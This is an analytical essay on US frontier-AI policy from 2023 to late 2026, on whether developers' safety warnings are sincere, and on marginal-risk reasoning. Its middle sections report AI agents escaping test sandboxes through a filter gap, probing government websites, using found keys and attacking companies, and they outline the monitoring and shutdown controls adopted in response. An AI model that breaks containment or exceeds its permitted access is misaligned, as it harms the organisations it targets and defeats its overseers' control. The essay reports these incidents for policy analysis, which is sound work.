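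Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's weights, the results of tests in which people deliberately looked for dangerous behaviour, and what they had done about those results. Until NIST wrote testing standards, the results had to include those from any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, or replicate itself.

The order set temporary thresholds based on computing power. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the developer used mainly biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second and met certain networking conditions. Such a cluster, running constantly at its maximum speed, would reach the first threshold in

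10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. At a more realistic third of its maximum speed, it would take about five weeks. No model on the market in October 2023 was known to have crossed the threshold, so the rule was written for the next generation.

Biden's reporting rules did not let officials delay or prevent the release of an AI model. If a company had trained a model above the threshold and found that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, it would have had to report that result to the Commerce Department, but it could then have released the model the next day. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some control over industries important to national defence and lets them demand information. A licence for AI models would have needed a clearer basis in statute.

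The order would have made officials more likely to learn of a problem in time, but it set no consequence if they did. Commerce proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office.

### The 2025 turn

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as the Republican platform had promised. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy, required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order, and gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

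In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, dropping the word "safety". In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

The administration had three main reasons. The first was competition with China. Officials expected the country with the best AI to gain economic and military advantages and set the standards that others followed, so a rule that slowed American companies would help a rival. The second was the burden of regulation. Vance warned that too much of it could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, since a large firm can absorb compliance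 costs that would put a small one out of business. The third was doubt about harms that had not happened. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The argument about small companies was strong against broad rules on every use of AI, but weaker against Biden's reporting requirement. Few companies could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and those that could were already testing their models. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, though no law required it. Sending the results to Commerce would have added some paperwork. An official worried about China could still object that reports to the government might leak, or that the reporting requirement would grow into a licensing requirement.

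The argument that the harms are speculative was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. At that time nobody could point to a model that had broken out of a test and into a company's network. Such incidents occurred in 2026, though none caused the mass casualties that supporters of licensing fear. Casper and colleagues also object to waiting for evidence because companies decide what to disclose.

The Action Plan was less dismissive of safety than the speeches. It acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Developers admit much the same in their system cards. The plan called for research into how models work and assigned CAISI to test them for national security risks. Federal officials therefore knew in 2025 that nobody fully understood frontier models, and decided to study the problem while releases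 continued.

### The attempts to override state laws

With no federal law on frontier models, states began writing their own laws, and the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Supporters argued that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican governors and state attorneys general, replied that Congress was removing the only protections in force without replacing them.

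On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a shorter ban with exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support the night before the vote. Without the compromise, even Cruz voted to remove the ban. The vote showed that senators would not accept a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, but it did not show that 99 of them opposed overriding state laws in principle.

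Republican leaders then failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also allowed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws and required them to draft a federal standard for Congress to pass.

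An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. But the order made federal legislation harder to negotiate. Republicans now wanted any federal bill on AI safety to override state laws, while many Democrats would give up state laws only in exchange for a strong federal law.

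### From an "FDA for AI" to a 30-day preview

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026, largely because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software flaws. White House officials began working on an order that would let the government see such models early. Some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

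The comparison with the FDA greatly overstated what the May draft contained. The FDA can keep an unproven drug off the market, but the draft let developers choose whether to give the government access to a model, for up to 90 days before sharing it with trusted partners. The draft also explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence, as the final order does.

Trump had planned to sign the executive order on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. He cancelled hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had reportedly pressed him overnight to drop the order, and Sacks called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell,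 2026) reports that he also said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order.

On June 2 Trump signed a new version in private. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable changes. The new version cut the 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

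Companies fought over the review even though they were free to decline it. Cooksey explains that many in the industry feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. The export controls on Anthropic ten days later, and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, gave some grounds for that fear.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that such an open-ended order would give officials new ways to control how companies develop and use AI. Both had a point, because the order gives the public no legal protection against a dangerous model but gives officials informal influence over companies that want to stay on good terms with them.

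Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the June order a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach. That is true relative to 2025, but the change from Biden's order is mixed. Officials can now examine a model itself, not just a company's report, but only if the developer agrees and only for cyber abilities. A developer that found signs of deception in its model would have had a federal reporting duty in 2024 but has none under the June order.

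### Congress in late 2026

By September 2026, Congress had several bipartisan bills to choose from, but none had enough support to reach the floor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Require public safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Not enough support for a floor vote |
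| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Not enough support for a floor vote |
| Lieu and Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Not enough support for a floor vote |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (Senate) | Let the government block unsafe models, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled, no text published |

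The most comprehensive of these came from California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Their 269-page June draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups also objected to its freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan defended the bill as a start that would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, where the public could see the work, rather than the national security agencies.

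The Senate talks came closer to giving the government a power to block. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the negotiators also wanted a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would override some state laws, such as those on AI help with nuclear or biological weapons. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

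Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that much of the disagreement was about who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for help with cyberattacks and weapons. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. The power to block a model depends heavily on this choice, because whoever runs the tests produces the evidence officials would take to court.

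The president opposed the whole effort. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". The same day, September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He called warnings about AI a "hoax". He was right that the government had found a power to use in June, under export law, though lawyers doubt that the law really provided it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down on their own, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China.

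Congress also had very little time. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the Senate bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and the House planned to sit for only one week between mid-September and the November 3 election. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" and that the committee could take up a bill only in the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

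Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee from January, which should make testing by national laboratories more likely and a weak federal standard that overrides state law less likely. Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

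## Whether developers' warnings are sincere, strategic or marketing

When Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September 2026, he was questioning the motives of the people giving them, without disputing any particular test result. Many people who want much stricter rules than he does share his suspicion, because the companies that warn about AI also sell it. Their executives may believe the warnings, hope for rules that hurt their rivals, or be advertising.

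### What each account predicts

If the warnings are sincere, developers should sometimes act against their own interests by delaying profitable releases and disclosing embarrassing failures. They should also express the same fears in private as in public.

If the warnings are strategic, we should expect a company to support rules that burden its rivals and resist rules that bind itself. Compliance costs are one such burden, and Vance argued that large firms can bear them more easily. Critics call this strategy regulatory capture, meaning that an industry or its biggest firms bend regulation to their own advantage.

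If the warnings are marketing, they should make the product sound powerful and appear around launches and fundraising. For example, a bank's security team might want to buy a model because its developer warns that it is good at hacking.

A warning can be sincere, strategic and marketing at once, because an executive can believe it and also welcome its effect on sales. The most useful evidence is therefore behaviour that only one of these explanations predicts.

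### Lobbying on rules that would bind the speaker

OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe looks strategic. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent EU officials in 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Under that reading, the Act's strictest duties would have fallen mostly on those customers. Altman had also said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

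OpenAI may have opposed a costly law without any larger strategy. Altman wanted licences for much stronger future models, whereas the EU had designed its high-risk category for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Mistral, a French developer that had not built its reputation on warnings, also lobbied hard against binding rules for general-purpose models that year.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a better test because it covered future frontier models and would have bound some of the developers who supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing such models, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

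Anthropic's support went partly against its own interests, since the bill's duties would have applied to it. But one change it had asked for removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe, leaving injunctions as the main tool until harm occurred. That weakened the bill in cases where a developer admits it cannot verify its model but no harm has yet occurred.

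By autumn 2026 OpenAI was also asking for rules that would bind it. On September 28, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models, and their customers to secure the systems they control. These proposals would cost OpenAI money, but they would also apply to smaller companies that host freely downloadable models. Stanciuc noted that OpenAI's letter to Newsom that month left out the court orders against risky models that Anthropic supported.

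### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading, Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

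Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

The exemption answers the claim about start-ups well but the broader charge less well, because a rule can also favour one large company over another. If Anthropic already runs more safety tests than Meta or xAI, a law requiring such tests would cost Anthropic less than those rivals. A reputation for caution may also help it sell to hospitals and banks.

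If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it did badly. In 2026 the administration labelled it a supply chain risk and used export controls that forced it to take two models offline. Anthropic kept criticising the administration's AI policy after Sacks's post, when a company concerned only with advantage would have had good reason to stop. This is some evidence of sincerity, or at least of a willingness to lose business over a public position.

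### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

The two companies' leaders also funded super PACs on opposite sides of the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. In July, Stan said such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic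 primary for Congress.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's warnings were strategic is that its chief executive asked Congress to require licences, but its president, Greg Brockman, later financed a campaign against a legislator whose law requires much less than a licence. Brockman's donations were his own and do not prove what the company's policy was. He might also sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but Leading the Future, the group he funded, was attacking state rules when no federal rules existed to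 replace them.

Anthropic's donations fit sincerity better, because they supported rules that would bind the company itself, but they also fit a strategy of backing rules that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. It treats neither side as the public's representative and argues that such sums drown out everyone else's views. Voters could hear two wealthy camps argue about AI regulation and still hear little from the people who would bear the risks.

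### Promises that changed as models improved

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with a "High" danger rating until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company said it would not make such changes lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective.

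Anthropic made a similar retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. A developer whose warnings are sincere could make either change if it believed that a careful company should stay at the frontier. But regulators can place little reliance on a safety commitment that lapses when a competitor doesn't follow it.

OpenAI's framework promised to "halt further development" of models rated "Critical" until the company had specified safeguards and security standards to match. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, outside experts told Fortune that the company might already have passed that threshold. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and confirmed on September 1 that it had. Between those dates, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.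 The timing invites suspicion, although a company may discover that its rules are inadequate only when a model reaches the threshold.

Researchers have found it easier to measure promises than sincerity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the contents of developers' policies, including conditions for halting development. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores companies on how far their public behaviour matched the commitments they began signing in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so they may understate work done in secret. They also show that companies that had signed the same promises behaved very differently. No comparable study seems to code developers'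 warnings and check them against later conduct.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI took its most expensive precautions after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring a model's work used about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

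Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases but neither was stopping.

A second pause followed in September. An OpenAI agent training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. On September 20 it found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. It stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences again by attacking them.

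OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. But Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development on September 25, hours after disclosing separate incidents on government websites. If so, the full halt lasted about six days, and only the affected run stopped for all eleven days.

On September 28 OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives met Trump at the White House.

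Its November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, suggests that the changes outlasted the publicity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them:

- OpenAI trains frontier research models without live internet access, and teams of its own models try to break out of the test environments.
- Monitors track everything those research models do, and work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet.
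- A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and does so by itself if the system fails.
- Each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

OpenAI made sacrifices in taking these steps, and an advertising campaign would not need most of them. They are stronger evidence that its warnings are sincere than anything it has said in a speech. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when it had done enough, and it acted after public incidents, while lawmakers were demanding action. The pauses delayed its work by weeks but did not change its direction, and by mid-November it had rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity too.

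Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

### Embarrassing incidents and private messages

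On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. The company had paused employees' access to the model. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had found developer keys for Education Department data, and that other agents had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. Disclosures like these are hard to explain as marketing, because a model that reposts public data sounds badly supervised rather than powerful, as one that breaks into a company does.

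OpenAI's record is weaker on how fully and quickly it disclosed incidents. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI was also slow to confirm the takeover of the German-language wiki. California's lawsuit alleges at least 80 escapes from test environments.

Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, and Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, headlined a story about them "Real worry or marketing?" The incidents could be both a real worry and useful for marketing, but Anthropic's finding that they involved reckless behavior by its models is unlikely to persuade a bank to use those models.

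Private messages are another way to check developers' sincerity. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, and the case made years of correspondence public. In 2015 Altman wrote to him that people would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In early 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing its work was useful for recruitment in the meantime. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion.

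OpenAI's founders were discussing the dangers before they had a product to advertise. The messages also show that they sometimes chose a public position for business reasons, and that someone could both fear the technology and want to get rich. Altman's message is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was trying to win the support of Musk, who was already warning about AI. Twelve former employees later argued, in a brief in the same case, that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. There is no comparable public archive for Anthropic.

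### Warnings that sell the product

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in the month it launched GPT-6 Astra, presents a danger rating as part of a product launch. It explains that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step, and includes a section on what this will mean for users.

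Some researchers think the warnings are hype. In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. The first argument is less convincing now that models have broken into real companies. The second is still reasonable, because legislators have limited time and warnings about extinction can draw their attention away from complaints about wages.

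System cards come out with the models they describe, so even honest warnings cluster around launches, and their timing is weaker evidence of marketing than it seems. Whether a warning comes before fundraising is no better as a test. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are moving towards stock listings, so almost anything they say now comes before a large sale of shares. A warning that makes the product less attractive, such as one that a model lies about its work, is more informative about whether the developer is sincere.

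### How much a costly action should count

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer is privately worried about its model, and starts by thinking there is a 1 in 3 chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 2. A statement costs nothing. Worried developers issue a warning 90% of the time, and unworried ones do so 75% of the time because it helps with lobbying and sales. By Bayes' rule, the regulator should multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

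½ × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) = 0.6.

Odds of 0.6 to 1 are a probability of 37.5%, so the warning has barely changed the regulator's mind.

Now suppose the developer delays a finished model at great expense, when nobody is pressing it to. Worried developers do this 30% of the time, and unworried ones only 5%:

½ × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. The delay gives the regulator much stronger evidence because a company that wasn't worried would rarely delay.

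A worried developer can still be wrong. For example, a model might be dangerous 50% of the time when its developer is worried and 10% of the time when its developer is not. If there is a 75% chance that a developer who accepts a costly delay is worried, the chance that its model is dangerous is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 40%.

| What the regulator sees | Chance the developer is worried | Chance the model is dangerous |
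|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 23% |
| A free warning | 38% | 25% |
| A costly delay under heavy public pressure | 43% | 27% |
| A costly delay with no pressure | 75% | 40% |

The third row covers the case where pressure from lawmakers leads 20% of unworried developers to delay as well. OpenAI's September pause probably belongs somewhere between the last two rows. The pause was expensive, but an unworried company might also have stopped work after its agents turned up on government websites.

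A regulator learns almost nothing new from a company's tenth warning, because a company that warns once for business reasons will usually keep doing so. If the warnings were independent, each would multiply the odds that the company is sincere by 1.2, and ten would raise them about sixfold, as much as the costly delay.

### Whether motive matters

A developer's motives are irrelevant to much of what a regulator needs to know. Sacks could be right about Anthropic's motives, for example, and Anthropic could still be right about its models. After the September escape, an inspector could read OpenAI's logs, examine the faulty filter and rerun the test, whether OpenAI disclosed the flaw out of conscience or to impress the White House. The EU's AI Office can already demand this kind of evidence.

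Motive matters more when officials depend on a company to decide what to reveal. At OpenAI, disagreements over disclosing an incident go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders. A company seeking an advantage could publish dangers that justify rules for its rivals and omit those that might justify halting its own model, without saying anything false. The problem is worst for alignment, because there is no accepted test for it and outsiders have to rely partly on the developer's judgement.

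Doubt about developers' motives also makes policymakers less willing to act. Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown, and after the September incidents he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An official who sees a warning as a sales pitch has an easy reason to ignore it, and opponents can accuse a legislator who supports Anthropic's proposals of working for Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's argument that a developer can lose ground if it holds back alone. A sceptic could take this as a request to slow everyone else down.

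Suspicion is still a poor reason not to examine the evidence. If Sacks is right, nobody should take Anthropic's account of its own models at face value, and the government needs independent testers more than it would if it trusted the company.

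## The argument that blocking one model changes nothing

An official who believes everything a developer admits about its model may still see no point in blocking it, because a rival sells something similar. Anthropic relied partly on this argument in June 2026, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The argument sometimes holds for misuse, but it is much weaker when nobody knows what either model can do, and it mostly fails for misalignment.

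### How to calculate marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the release goes ahead minus the expected harm if it does not:

*M* = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release).

In the invented release described earlier, selling the model now is worth $2 billion to its developer. Suppose the model is dangerous mainly because criminals could misuse it, and that a rival's model already gives them a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster this year, an expected loss of $10 billion. With both models on sale, the chance rises to 1.005% and the expected loss to $10.05 billion. The marginal risk is therefore $50 million, and blocking the new model would sacrifice $2 billion to avoid it.

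The answer changes if the government can act on both models. Keeping both off the market might cost $4 billion, but it would prevent the whole $10.05 billion. The new model is equally dangerous in both calculations, and only the assumption about the rival differs.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines a developer could use to measure a model's marginal risk, including what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate the absolute risk well. They object to the competitor baseline, which is unusual in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline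 had killed more passengers.

### When a rival's model is a real substitute

For misuse, Williams and colleagues find that the argument holds only under certain conditions:

- criminals know that the rival's model can help them;
- they can switch to it easily;
- using both models together gives them no advantage over using one.

A skilled gang that wants help with malware probably meets the first two conditions. A lone novice may not, because he may know only the most famous chatbot. If that chatbot's developer loosens its filters because an obscure model has none, the novice gets help he would not otherwise have found.

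Outside testers got a working attack only by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model, so the last condition failed unless Anthropic is right that weaker models could do about as well alone.

The number of accidents depends on the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a second starts doing the same, the second harms its own users too.

A developer also has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some safeguards secret and that published test results are often not comparable. Anthropic could not even establish whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

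This is a serious problem for unverified models, because being uncertain about two risks does not make them equal. Suppose experts can say only that each of two models gives criminals between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. Both developers could write the same sentence in their system cards about being unable to rule out the danger. But if the new model is at the top of that range and the rival's is at the bottom, releasing the new one adds almost one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $9.9 billion in expected loss.

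### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly measured what a model adds to an internet search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, but chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Frontier models have also improved greatly since mid-2025.

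Even a precise result would not settle the competitor argument, because the trial compared AI with no AI. Researchers would have to give one group the rival's model and a second group both models to learn what one adds to the other. The closest public evidence is Anthropic's comparison involving Fable 5, which covered only a few software flaws. Williams and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks do not explain how the companies would make such comparisons.

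### Ten releases that each add a little

Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the models already on sale. If asked at the start, it would have rejected a total yearly chance above 0.5%. Ten models then come out in turn, each adding 0.09 points, which raises the total by 0.9 points.

| Release | Added by this release | Total yearly chance | Expected yearly loss |
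|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.09 points | 0.09% | $0.9 billion |
| 5th | 0.09 points | 0.45% | $4.5 billion |
| 6th | 0.09 points | 0.54% | $5.4 billion |
| 10th | 0.09 points | 0.90% | $9 billion |

Every model passes, but the sixth takes the total risk past the limit and the tenth takes it to nearly twice the limit. Williams and colleagues compare this pattern to a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. Blocking the sixth model would only return the total to 0.45%, and its developer could fairly ask why it should be blocked because of risk that five earlier releases created.

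The regulator could have avoided part of the problem by comparing the expected harm of each release with its benefit. If each release were worth $2 billion a year to society, its $0.9 billion of expected harm might be acceptable. But a developer's revenue overstates that benefit, because some of the revenue comes from customers who leave a rival. If society gains only $500 million from each release, the regulator should have rejected even the first.

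A regulator needs a fixed baseline to see how much risk has built up over successive releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which set out in May 2026 how the company meets its legal duties, measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Measured against a baseline like that, the tenth release in the example shows the full 0.9%. But if the other nine models stay on sale, blocking the tenth still prevents only 0.09 percentage points, so the regulator also needs to compare the model with what is currently available to see what blocking it alone would achieve.

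### Two developers who each expect the other to release

Suppose developers A and B have each finished an unverified model. If only one releases its model, it gains $2 billion and the other loses $1 billion as customers leave. If both release, neither wins customers from the other, and each loses $0.5 billion through its share of the expected damage, such as lawsuits.

| | B holds back | B releases |
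|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −$1 billion; B: +$2 billion |
| **A releases** | A: +$2 billion; B: −$1 billion | A: −$0.5 billion; B: −$0.5 billion |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains $2 billion instead of nothing, and if B releases, A loses $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion. B faces the same choice, so both release and both end up worse off than if neither had. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would not have stopped the other.

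Now suppose that customers and courts punish a lone releaser so heavily that releasing alone loses $0.3 billion. Each developer would then release only if it expected the other to. Believable promises to hold back could prevent a release in this version of the game, but not in the original, where each developer gains by breaking its promise.

A fine of more than $2 billion could keep both developers in the original game from releasing. Under the maximum EU fine in the earlier example, $1.2 billion, a developer that released alone would still gain $0.8 billion. The other would lose $1.7 billion if it released too, so it would do better to hold back. The fine would therefore reduce the number of unverified models on the market from two to one.

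### The clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each written a version of this reasoning into their rules. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not mention competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added the clause on less careful rivals described earlier, under which it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

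The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because a developer whose rival has no safeguards can meet it with almost any safeguard. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer can set the industry's baseline.

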